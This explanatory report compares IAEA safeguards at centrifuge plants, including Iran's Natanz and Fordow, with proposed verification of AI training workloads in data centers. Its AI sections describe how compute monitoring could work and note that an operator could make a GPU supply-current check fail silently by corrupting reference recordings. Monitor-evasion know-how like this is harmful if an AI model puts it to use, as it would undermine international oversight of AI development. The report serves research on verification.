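# Telling weapons-relevant from civilian activity in nuclear facilities and AI data centers

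## What makes a nuclear plant or a data center hard to classify as civilian or military?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, which allows its members to run reactors and enrichment plants but forbids all except five of them to have nuclear weapons. Workload verification, a newer and still experimental counterpart for artificial intelligence, means checking from outside that a data center ran the computing jobs, or workloads, that its operator declared, and no others.

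Nuclear plants and data centers are hard to classify because a lawful facility, run for ordinary commercial reasons, contains equipment that could serve a prohibited purpose with little or no alteration. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs, and chips that answer customers' questions during the day can train a new model at night. An inspector therefore learns little from identifying the equipment, and also needs to know what it is doing now, what it did last month, and how soon it could be switched to another use.

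### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear explosive needs a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction, and states have two practical ways of getting one.

One way to make material for a nuclear weapon is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with its own atomic mass) that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and about 99.3% uranium-238, which does not sustain one. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* classes enriched uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched. It calls highly enriched uranium "direct use" material because it could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Some research reactors use fuel enriched to just under 20%. Iran began producing uranium enriched to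 60% in 2021, a grade with very few civilian uses, and weapon designers prefer about 90%.

Uranium enrichment grades are points on a continuous scale, and a centrifuge works the same way above 20% enrichment as below it. An operator can feed the product of one round of enrichment into the next. Most of the separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) needed to reach weapons grade is already done when the uranium is fit for a power reactor. A stock of reactor-grade uranium is therefore a legitimate commercial product that also gives its owner a long head start toward weapons-grade material.

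The other way is to make plutonium, which occurs in nature only in trace amounts. Inside a reactor, a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. This happens in every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, whatever its operator intends. The plutonium stays in the highly radioactive spent fuel until someone dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Reprocessing also has a civilian use, because plants can mix the plutonium with uranium and burn it as fresh fuel. A state seeking weapons could take spent fuel from a declared reactor. It could also irradiate undeclared uranium targets in the reactor and then remove them, which is the IAEA's example of misuse.

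Plutonium has no equivalent of uranium's 20% enrichment line. The IAEA treats it all as direct use material unless plutonium-238 makes up 80% or more. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% is good evidence of a civilian purpose, but an inspector who finds separated plutonium has to ask how much there is, where it came from and where it is going.

### What the IAEA undertakes to detect

The safeguards agreement that a non-nuclear-weapon state signs with the IAEA has a fairly narrow objective, which is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time and to deter it through the risk of early discovery. Diversion means removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Unexplained missing material is therefore enough, and inspectors do not have to find a bomb program or prove intent.

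These agreements allow some military uses of nuclear material. A state may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine, provided that it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and promises not to use the material in explosives. Inspectors check whether they can account for nuclear material, which corresponds only roughly to whether its use is civilian or military.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA judges a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It allows for processing losses, so it is larger than the minimum the physics requires. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% or 28 kg enriched to 90%. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

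The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal bomb components, assuming the necessary plants exist and the state has already rehearsed the process. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals, listed in the 2001 edition of the glossary, on those estimates, and the goals determine how often it needs to inspect.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
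|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in oxides and other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's own principle is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the top row falls short of this. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the IAEA's goal required detection. The IAEA accepts even longer intervals in states where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear activity exists.

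Nuclear safeguards have never guaranteed certainty. In 2001 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned its sampling around a detection probability of 90% where it wanted high assurance and 20% where it accepted low assurance, and it usually kept the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less. Any assessment of whether AI inspection could be "as good as nuclear inspection" should take these figures into account.

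### Chips, training runs and thresholds

The main equipment in an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors, or GPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system. A cluster is usually in one building, because distance slows communication between chips, but it can span more than one.

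The cluster trains or runs a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that changes the weights, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce output, such as a reply to a customer.

Training comes in several forms. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns by predicting enormous amounts of text or other data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical records or computer code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which is one reason an observer may struggle to separate training from the rest of a data center's work.

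Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs, single floating-point operations such as one addition or multiplication. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years at full speed to reach that total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The American order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. This was an attempt to account for a run's subject matter as well as its size, and it is about as close as any such rule has come to singling out training relevant to weapons.

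### The enrichment analogy and its limits

Sastry and colleagues compare producing AI models with producing enriched uranium. Miners produce ore, mills turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips yields a model below or above some level of capability. Each process is slow, difficult and expensive, and each yields something with both safe and harmful uses. Chips may be easier to control at the source than uranium, because some steps in chip production depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reuses the comparison in a proposal for an international AI agency.

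Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between uranium and computing hardware has limits. A capable AI model has many more uses than enriched uranium, which has only a few. Computing hardware is not radioactive, so the detectors that find uranium at a border cannot detect chips. The analogy is also inexact because chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so the closer counterpart of uranium is data, and that of an enrichment plant is a data center.

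Nuclear inspectors mostly track material. Enriched uranium stays enriched, so an inspector can measure it weeks after enrichment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with AI data centers, where inspectors would find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computation. This is true for an inspector who arrives after the computation has finished. But a chip draws current and gives off heat while it runs, and experiments are needed to show how much those signals reveal.

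The most serious limit of the nuclear comparison is that model weights can be copied. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, whereas a kilogram of highly enriched uranium can be in only one place. Bomb designs can be copied too, but a state that obtains one still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, and history suggests that the design alone is often not enough. Someone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, which takes far more computing power than running the model. A safeguards inspector who discovers a diversion of nuclear material late may still be able to recover it, but this may be impossible after a forbidden training run because the weights may already have been copied.

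Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. Baker considers only AI training that uses specialised chips on an industrial scale, and concludes that the foreseeable problems of secrecy, cost and legal precedent could be reduced to a level already managed in nuclear arms control. This would require preparation, chiefly developing a secure way to inspect chips without revealing what is on them. Baker acknowledges that states currently care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and would tolerate less of a burden from verification.

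### The forbidden category does not exist yet

Data centers also pose a legal problem that nuclear plants do not, because no treaty defines a "weapons-relevant" training run. The IAEA did not have to decide what to look for, since the treaty had already forbidden nuclear explosives and only a short list of materials can be used to make them. Most AI training is civilian, such as training models to write software, translate documents or recommend films. But a model that could help someone build a weapon may well come out of a general-purpose run whose developers were thinking about office work. States would have to agree on what to forbid before inspectors could enforce it.

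In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list rules that states might choose, including safety tests before a model goes into wide use, a halt to the development of models with unmanageable risks, and public disclosure of large models. Only one of the listed rules, a restriction on frontier models specialised for military purposes, is military in the ordinary sense. Inspectors might check it by looking for weapons data in the training set. But Baker and colleagues point out that small systems are often good enough for narrow military tasks, and the methods they describe cover computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. The military restriction is therefore among the hardest rules to check by watching large clusters, although it sounds the most like nuclear arms control.

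They treat drafting good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. A limit on FLOP or on a test score may be easy to state but still miss the harm it was meant to prevent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) has a similar gap between what inspectors can measure and what governments care about. The things it considers verifiable now or soon include the amount of computing power, its split between training and inference, and its location, but none of these shows what the computing is for. The Board found that experts disagree about whether hardware devices could ever settle such questions between rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

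### Four requirements for a check

If states agreed on a forbidden category of activity, checking a declared nuclear plant or data center would require a measurable sign of that activity, a declaration to compare with the facts, a measurement that the operator cannot falsify, and enough time to respond.

Enrichment level is a nearly ideal marker of weapons relevance. It is a numerical property of the material itself, and uranium enriched to 90% is as dangerous today as it was in 1945. The obvious candidate for AI, the amount of computation in a training run, is weaker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base much of their analysis on it but describe the size of a pretraining run as only sometimes a proxy for risk. They add that agreements may later have to address inference or the training that follows pretraining. Another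 weakness is that developers reach a given capability with less computation as chips and algorithms improve, so a threshold that catches dangerous models one year may miss them a few years later.

A declaration is the operator's statement of what the facility contains and does. The verifier, the party that checks the declaration, can compare a facility with it even when there is no realistic way to determine the facility's purpose directly. For AI, Baker and colleagues divide this work into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared uses of computing power are real and within the rules, and that no large undeclared uses exist on known or hidden clusters. The nuclear record shows why the second task matters. By Baker's account, the strongest IAEA system has had no known major failure, but the earlier one, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones, and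 Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections.

Operators who cheat will also try to spoil the measurement. The IAEA's catalogue of concealment methods includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. The agency therefore uses its own instruments, seals and cameras. In a data center, the operator controls the software that would normally report what the chips are doing, so a verifier needs evidence from outside that software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a current probe controlled by the verifier and found that an operator could still make the check fail without any alarm by corrupting the reference recordings of permitted work.

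The two fields differ most in how quickly inspectors need to detect a violation. Inspectors can leave up to a year between checks on low enriched uranium because turning it into bomb components takes three to twelve months, and governments can use whatever time remains after detection to object, threaten or intervene. For a training run, the equivalent period runs from when the operator diverts the chips to when the weights are good enough to be worth copying. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for real-time monitoring and, ideally, devices that block violations outright. No agreement yet sets a target for how quickly inspectors should detect a violation at a cluster of AI chips.

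## How do inspectors know what a centrifuge plant is producing?

Uranium arrives at a centrifuge plant in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. The operator heats a cylinder at a feed station, and the gas passes through cascades, which are sets of centrifuges piped together. The cascades separate the gas into the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the tails, which are poorer in it. Both solidify in other cylinders at withdrawal stations. The centrifuges hold little uranium at any moment compared with what passes through them in a year, so much of an inspector's work concerns the cylinders.

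The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists three violations that inspectors need to detect. The operator could remove uranium from the declared flow, feed in undeclared uranium to make extra product at the usual enrichment, or enrich uranium beyond the declared maximum. The third is the most dangerous because it could produce bomb material. Each violation leaves different traces, so inspectors need several kinds of check.

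### Checking the cylinders

Inspectors choose cylinders at random from the operator's inventory list and weigh them. The operator's scale is usually the most accurate one available, so the IAEA can keep certified weights under seal at the plant to test it. Weighing takes minutes and shows whether someone has removed uranium from a cylinder. It is almost no help in determining enrichment, because a cylinder of natural uranium weighs practically the same as one of uranium enriched to 5%.

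An inspector can check the enrichment of uranium in a cylinder by holding a gamma detector against it. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Uranium is so dense that it absorbs most of the rays from deep inside the cylinder, so the detector mainly registers the outer layer, and the count rate depends on that layer's enrichment. The measurement takes minutes. It can detect a product cylinder that someone has refilled with natural uranium, or one whose contents are much more enriched than the label states.

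Small discrepancies require laboratory analysis. Inspectors take a sample of the uranium hexafluoride and send it to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, where chemists measure how much of it is uranium. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, then measures the share of each isotope. This analysis is the most accurate check on a cylinder's enrichment, and it can reveal the repeated removal of amounts too small for a handheld device to detect. Results can take up to three weeks, according to *OLEM* (2016) from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which develops inspection instruments for the IAEA.

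IAEA guidance calls for the operator to make all receipts and shipments available and for inspectors to verify a random sample of at least 20% of the flow. A standard product cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, so at 5% enrichment one cylinder contains roughly one significant quantity. If the operator has emptied one cylinder out of 100, an inspector who checks 20 has a 20% chance of picking it.

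The operator might instead take a tenth of the contents from each of ten cylinders. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of cylinders to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of cylinders, D is the number the operator has tampered with, and β is the highest chance inspectors will accept of missing all the tampered ones. With 100 cylinders, ten of them tampered with, and a 10% chance of missing them all, inspectors need to check 21. Catching the single empty cylinder with the same confidence would take 90 checks. Spreading the removal over more cylinders makes a random check more likely to include one that was tampered with, but makes the shortfall in each harder to measure. Inspectors therefore combine many quick measurements with a few precise ones.

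An operator who knew when inspectors were coming could also adjust the records beforehand. Some plants therefore use a "mailbox", a record whose entries the operator cannot later change. The operator enters the data for each cylinder soon after filling or disconnecting it, then keeps the cylinder in place for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive at random times and compare the cylinders with the entries.

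Once inspectors have verified a cylinder, they can seal it so that they do not have to measure it again. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the cylinder but does not prevent them from doing so. Simple seals consist of a wire or fibre loop and a uniquely marked body, which inspectors examine at the plant or at IAEA headquarters. Electronic seals record the time of each opening and can report it remotely. Cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations can record someone connecting an undeclared cylinder, so they help detect undeclared feed as well as removal. How soon inspectors see the images depends on whether the camera transmits them or stores them until the next visit. A broken seal or a gap in the recording does not prove diversion, so inspectors measure the material again to determine whether any was diverted.

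### Measuring the gas as it flows

Cylinder checks could come too late if an operator decided to make weapons-grade uranium quickly. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, of Princeton University, calculated that a large commercial plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month if its operator reconfigured one-eighth of its capacity and used ten days' worth of 5% enriched uranium it had already produced. At that rate, the plant would produce about a dozen significant quantities during a three-week wait for a laboratory result.

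The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) is meant to shorten that delay. It is a gamma detector, fixed to the outside of a pipe, that takes readings continuously without an inspector present. *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, 2014) describes a system for the pipes that carry gas to and from the cascades, based on lessons from two earlier instruments. One of these, also a fixed monitor, was designed only to show whether highly enriched uranium was present. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA had deployed OLEM at centrifuge plants by 2016.

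The monitor counts the same 186 keV gamma rays as a handheld detector. Their number rises with enrichment, but it also rises when there is more gas in the pipe. The instrument therefore uses temperature and pressure readings to calculate the density of the gas and correct for it. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, give the relation as:

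E = K × C / D

E is the enrichment in per cent, C is the counts per second from the gas, and D is the density of the uranium hexafluoride in kilograms per cubic metre. K is a constant that depends on the pipe and how the software processes the counts. For one method and a 1.5-inch steel pipe, K was about 0.295. A reading of 14 counts per second at a density of 0.9 would then mean an enrichment of about 4.6%.

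To test this, March-Leuba and colleagues put gas at five enrichment levels, from 0.71% to 93.7%, through a test loop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and recorded a gamma spectrum every ten minutes. They set the constant using the 4.62% gas and found it consistent with the other levels. The 93.7% gas was unmistakable because it produced more than six times as many counts as the 4.62% gas at about a third of the pressure. Its exact enrichment was harder to determine because they measured it at low pressure, where a small error in the pressure reading affects the result more.

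A working plant is harder to measure than a test loop because uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, and these deposits emit the same gamma rays as the gas. *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (Smith, Jarman and colleagues, 2016) identifies separating the two signals as the main difficulty. The monitor's software separates them using changes in gas pressure, such as those that occur when the operator swaps cylinders. The signal from the gas rises and falls with its density, while the signal from the deposits stays the same. On a plot of count rate against gas density, the slope of the line gives the enrichment, and the count rate at zero density is the background.

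This way of estimating the background fails if the pressure barely changes. The software can instead use an earlier calibration and the operator's declared enrichment. A false declaration at that time would distort later readings, so inspectors would want a laboratory sample from the same period.

The pressure reading is another weak point. According to *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a summary from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the monitor's design relies on a pressure signal shared with the operator, and the IAEA wants an independent way to measure the density. By the formula above, an operator who inflated the density reading by 10% could make uranium enriched to 5.5% look like 5%. Passing off 90% enriched uranium as 5% would take an 18-fold inflation, which would be very hard to hide. The monitor is therefore much less vulnerable to this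 most dangerous kind of cheating than to a small excess in enrichment.

The monitor's main use is to catch enrichment above the declared level. It could also help detect the other two violations if inspectors combined its readings with continuous weighing of the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations, which would give the kilograms of uranium-235 going in and coming out. But the monitor measures only the gas in the pipe it is attached to, so an operator could avoid it by drawing gas off before that pipe. This is one reason inspectors also need to see the cascades.

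### Inside the cascade hall

Inspectors can begin checking a plant before it contains any uranium. The state has to send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build, and inspectors check that information against the real building, a process called design information verification. They may visit before the builders pour the concrete. Later they walk through the plant with detailed drawings and look for pipes, valves or withdrawal points that the drawings do not show. They repeat these checks throughout the plant's life.

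An inspector can spot an unexpected pipe on the day of the visit, although tracing the piping of a large plant takes longer. Design verification mostly catches preparations for a violation, such as a new connection for undeclared feed or a rearrangement that would allow higher enrichment. It also lets inspectors estimate the plant's capacity. At some plants, they compare the estimate with the separative work needed to turn the declared feed into the declared product and tails. If the declared output accounts for much less work than the plant could have done, either some centrifuges stood idle or the operator did not declare all of its production.

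Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA gives a week's notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles only uranium enriched to 5% or less. A week may be long enough to remove a temporary pipe. The agreement also allows some inspections without notice, and the IAEA uses limited frequency unannounced access at centrifuge plants declared to operate at 5% or below. Inspectors enter the cascade halls at short notice, often along an agreed route that keeps commercially secret equipment out of view. They look for changes to the piping, check seals and measure the gas in the pipes with portable gamma detectors. To interpret a reading, they must be able to follow the pipe by eye from the detector back to the cascade. Visual checks and portable measurements can reveal undeclared feed or excess enrichment the same day, but only if signs of it are still there when the inspectors arrive.

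Swipe samples can reveal enrichment that took place before the visit. Handling uranium releases tiny particles that settle on surfaces. Since 1996, inspectors have collected these particles by wiping surfaces in cascade halls with very clean cotton cloths. They work in pairs so that only one person touches the cloth, and they may first swipe their own hands and clothes to check for uranium from another site.

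Analysing the whole swipe cloth gives an average enrichment, which can hide a few particles of highly enriched uranium among thousands of reactor-grade ones. Laboratories therefore also pick out individual particles, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure the isotopes in each. A single highly enriched particle can show that the plant handled uranium above its declared enrichment, but not how much there was or whether the operator made it deliberately. Both questions arose over particles found at Iran's Fordow plant in 2023. The work needs specialised laboratories and can take weeks or longer, so swipes are better for exposing past violations than for stopping one in progress.

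### What the yearly balance can show

Once a year, the operator measures its whole stock of uranium, and inspectors verify the result. They then compare the stock with the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a plant that handles gas, the uranium balance almost never comes to exactly zero. Scales and spectrometers have small errors, and some uranium stays behind in pipes and equipment, where it is hard to measure. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than these errors would normally produce. The IAEA's benchmark for such errors at an enrichment plant is a standard deviation of 0.2%. It dates from the 1970s, and a well-run modern plant may do better.

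The table applies this benchmark to two hypothetical plants, one four times the size of the other, and assumes a standard deviation of 0.2% of the year's receipts. The alarm threshold is two standard deviations, which a plant with nothing missing would exceed about 2% of the time.

| Kilograms of uranium-235 | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Receipts | 10,000 | 40,000 |
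| Shipments | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| Closing stock | 2,470 | 9,880 |
| Material unaccounted for | 30 | 120 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 80 |
| Alarm level | 40 | 160 |
| Chance of an alarm if 75 kg is really missing | 96% | 14% |

Neither plant sets off the alarm, although the gap at the larger one is 120 kg, more than one and a half significant quantities of low enriched uranium. Both plants measure equally well in percentage terms, but the significant quantity is 75 kg whatever the plant's size. The problem is worse for highly enriched uranium, for which a significant quantity contains only 25 kg of uranium-235. Even at the smaller plant, losing that amount would trigger the alarm only about 23% of the time. Balances at reprocessing plants have the same weakness.

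Inspectors can learn more from the balance by following it over several years. If the smaller plant reported a gap of 30 kg in each of four years, the total gap would be 120 kg. If the yearly errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the total gap would be three times its standard deviation of 40 kg. But a scale that always reads slightly high would produce a similar trend, so inspectors would still have to look for the cause.

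The balance also depends on honest records. If an operator removes uranium but still lists the original contents of every cylinder, the balance shows no gap, and inspectors can find the discrepancy only by measuring one of the affected cylinders. An operator can also hide a removal by recording the missing uranium as waste. The balance does not detect undeclared feed if the operator keeps both the feed and the resulting product off the books. It is therefore mainly a check on the removal of declared material, and it is slow because the result comes only after the yearly stocktaking.

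### Why uranium-235 is such a useful mark

Most of these checks depend on the amount or share of uranium-235, which hardly changes in storage because its half-life is about 700 million years. Gamma detectors and mass spectrometers measure it in unrelated ways, so an operator who deceived one would still have to deceive the other.

An operator can falsify records or tamper with gauges, but cannot use software to change the share of uranium-235 in a cylinder. The practical way to lower that share is to mix in less enriched uranium, which would undo the enrichment the operator was trying to hide. Even then, particles from the earlier production could remain on surfaces in the hall.

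The mark is less helpful for uranium enriched to ordinary levels. Uranium at 4% looks the same whether the operator means to sell it as reactor fuel or send it to a secret plant for further enrichment. To detect such a diversion, inspectors at the declared plant have to notice that some of the uranium is missing.

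## Did inspectors catch the changes to Iran's cascades at Natanz and Fordow?

Inspectors caught the changes while they could enter the plants. Iran announced most of the changes it made between 2019 and 2023, and the IAEA confirmed them on site. In January 2023 Iran altered the connection between two cascades at Fordow without notice. Inspectors found out within five days but never established why Iran had done it. Since June 2025 inspectors have not been inside any Iranian enrichment plant, and they no longer know where the country's highly enriched uranium is.

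### What the 2015 deal allowed

The standard safeguards agreement sets no ceiling on enrichment. Iran accepted a ceiling in return for sanctions relief in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which it concluded in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The nuclear limits are in the deal's *Annex I*, which the European External Action Service (EEAS) publishes.

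Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, and to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level (about 203 kg of uranium). Natanz was to be its only enrichment site. The main plant there was allowed to run 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, the IR-1, in 30 cascades. A pilot plant there could test newer types, but only in ways that did not accumulate enriched uranium.

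The rule for Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, was simpler. Iran could keep up to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, some for separating isotopes of other elements, but for 15 years it could not enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material at the site. Any uranium gas in a Fordow cascade would have been a breach, whatever its enrichment level. The IAEA first had to measure the residue of earlier enrichment so that it would not mistake old uranium for new.

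The deal also gave inspectors much more access than they have in most countries. They could enter the relevant buildings at Natanz and Fordow daily on request. Iran accepted online enrichment monitors and electronic seals, and agreed to 130 to 150 designated inspectors. Cameras and seals also covered stages that ordinary safeguards largely don't, including the production of uranium ore concentrate, the storage of spare centrifuges, and the workshops that make rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of a centrifuge.

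Iran also agreed to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one, and to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places outside the declared plants. If Iran resisted a request to visit a suspected secret site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve the dispute. The IAEA later put the cost of the Additional Protocol and the deal's monitoring at €9.8 million a year.

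### From 3.67% to 60%

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one. The IAEA's quarterly report of 28 February 2023, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, gives the dates. Iran's stockpile had passed the limit by 1 July 2019. A week later Iran began enriching to as much as 5%, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20% on 4 January 2021 and to 60% on 17 April 2021.

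| | Limit under the deal | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest declared enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 203 kg | 3,761 kg (estimate) |
| Cascades enriching uranium at the main Natanz plant | 30, all IR-1 | 50, including 14 of newer types |
| Cascades enriching uranium at Fordow | None | 6 producing up to 20%, 2 producing up to 60% |

IAEA inspectors recorded which cascades were running on a given day, what Iran was feeding into them and what level of enrichment it declared. They could tell other governments that Iran had passed a limit, but they had no power to make it comply, and the deal failed even though the inspections at Natanz worked.

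### What the IAEA stopped seeing in 2021 and 2022

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol. For the next 15 months the IAEA's cameras and instruments kept recording, but Iran did not let the agency see the data. In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove the equipment installed for the deal. Within three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant, and a flow monitor at a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. They stored the equipment in Iran under IAEA seals.

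If Iran had released the recordings made before June 2022, the IAEA could have compared them with Iran's records. There were no recordings for the following months. By February 2023 the agency had concluded that it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made, and could not exclude production "significantly higher" than it had previously observed. It would have to set a new baseline by counting what Iran presented.

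Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2023) write in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that even if every declared plant is in order, Iran could build up a secret stock of advanced centrifuges. Two or three cascades of them at a hidden site, they write, would be enough to bring 60% enriched uranium to weapons grade quickly. The IAEA put cameras back in workshops at Isfahan in May 2023, but this could not fill the 11-month gap in the recordings.

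Inspectors lost less inside the three enrichment plants. They still had regular access, although Iran no longer granted daily access on request. They could measure enriched uranium once it had left the cascades, but until the yearly stocktaking they had to rely on Iran's estimates of the uranium still in the equipment.

### The undeclared change at Fordow

On 20 November 2022 Iran gave the IAEA an updated design information questionnaire for Fordow. Operators use this form to describe a plant and how they will run it. Iran declared that it would connect two cascades, each with 166 newer IR-6 centrifuges, and use them to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Inspectors went to Fordow two days later and found the cascades running as declared. On 25 November the IAEA told Iran that it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

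The IAEA described what happened next in a special report of 1 February 2023. Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January. After the inspection that day, Iran changed how the two cascades were connected. The IAEA knows the date of the change only because Iran supplied it. Inspectors noticed the change on another unannounced visit on 21 January. Iran was still feeding in uranium enriched to 5% to make 60% uranium, but the connection was "substantially different" from the one in the questionnaire, and the 60% product now came from the other cascade.

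On 23 January the agency told Iran in writing that it had failed to meet Article 45 of its safeguards agreement, which requires Iran to declare such changes before making them. Two days later Iran provided a new questionnaire describing the new arrangement, and inspectors checked the plant against it.

World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* reports that on 3 February France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said the lack of notice undermined timely detection. They also rejected as "inadequate" an Iranian claim that the change was an error. Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Nasser Kanaani responded that Iran had notified the IAEA on 17 November and that the questionnaire had specified "all the modes of enrichment". The ministry said Iran had owed no further notice because nothing found in January contradicted the questionnaire. This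 position is hard to reconcile with the claim that the change was an error.

The questionnaire is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it described the new arrangement. But the IAEA had a copy and did not find the arrangement in it. Iran would also have had no obvious reason to submit another version in January if the November one had already covered the change.

### Why the inspectors noticed

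The inspectors noticed the change because they arrived unannounced and could compare what they saw with Iran's declaration. Iran has to admit them to such inspections within two hours. With a week's notice, it might have had time to restore the declared connection.

Without the questionnaire, the inspectors would have seen nothing obviously wrong in the hall, since two connected cascades were enriching uranium from 5% to 60%, as they had been in November. An instrument that measured only the product's enrichment might also have missed the change, because the declared product was the same. Under the original deal, any enrichment at Fordow was a breach, but by 2023 inspectors had to distinguish one way of making highly enriched uranium from another.

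Iran may or may not have deliberately waited for the inspectors to leave on 16 January. An operator who expects a gap after each visit can act then. Choosing inspection days at random removes that predictable gap, because a visit today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. With a one-in-five chance of a visit each day, the average wait is five days, but there is still an 11% chance of no visit for ten days.

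Five days was soon enough in this case. Fordow made 19.2 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60% in the 12 weeks to 13 February, so five days' production at that rate contained just under half a kilogram of uranium-235, about 2% of a significant quantity. The margin would have been much smaller if Iran had been trying to make a bomb quickly from the 60% enriched uranium it already had. Albright and colleagues estimated that this could take as little as 12 days.

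### The particles enriched to 83.7%

On 22 January, the day after the discovery, inspectors took swipe samples at the point where the plant samples its product. Albright and colleagues think the undeclared connection probably prompted the swipes. The laboratory found particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7%, not far below weapons grade.

Iran replied on 20 February that there may have been "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels", either when it started enriching uranium to 60% in November or when it replaced a feed cylinder. Such spikes can be accidental, although a Daily Maverick news report (2023) described this one as relatively large.

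On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected the plant's 60% product since November. The laboratory found that the cylinder's contents were enriched to no more than 60%. This is useful evidence because gas from different days mixes in the cylinder. Adding 1 kg at 83.7% to 19 kg at 60% would raise the average to about 61.2%, a difference that a mass spectrometer can easily measure. But the sample provides no evidence about gas that never reached the cylinder.

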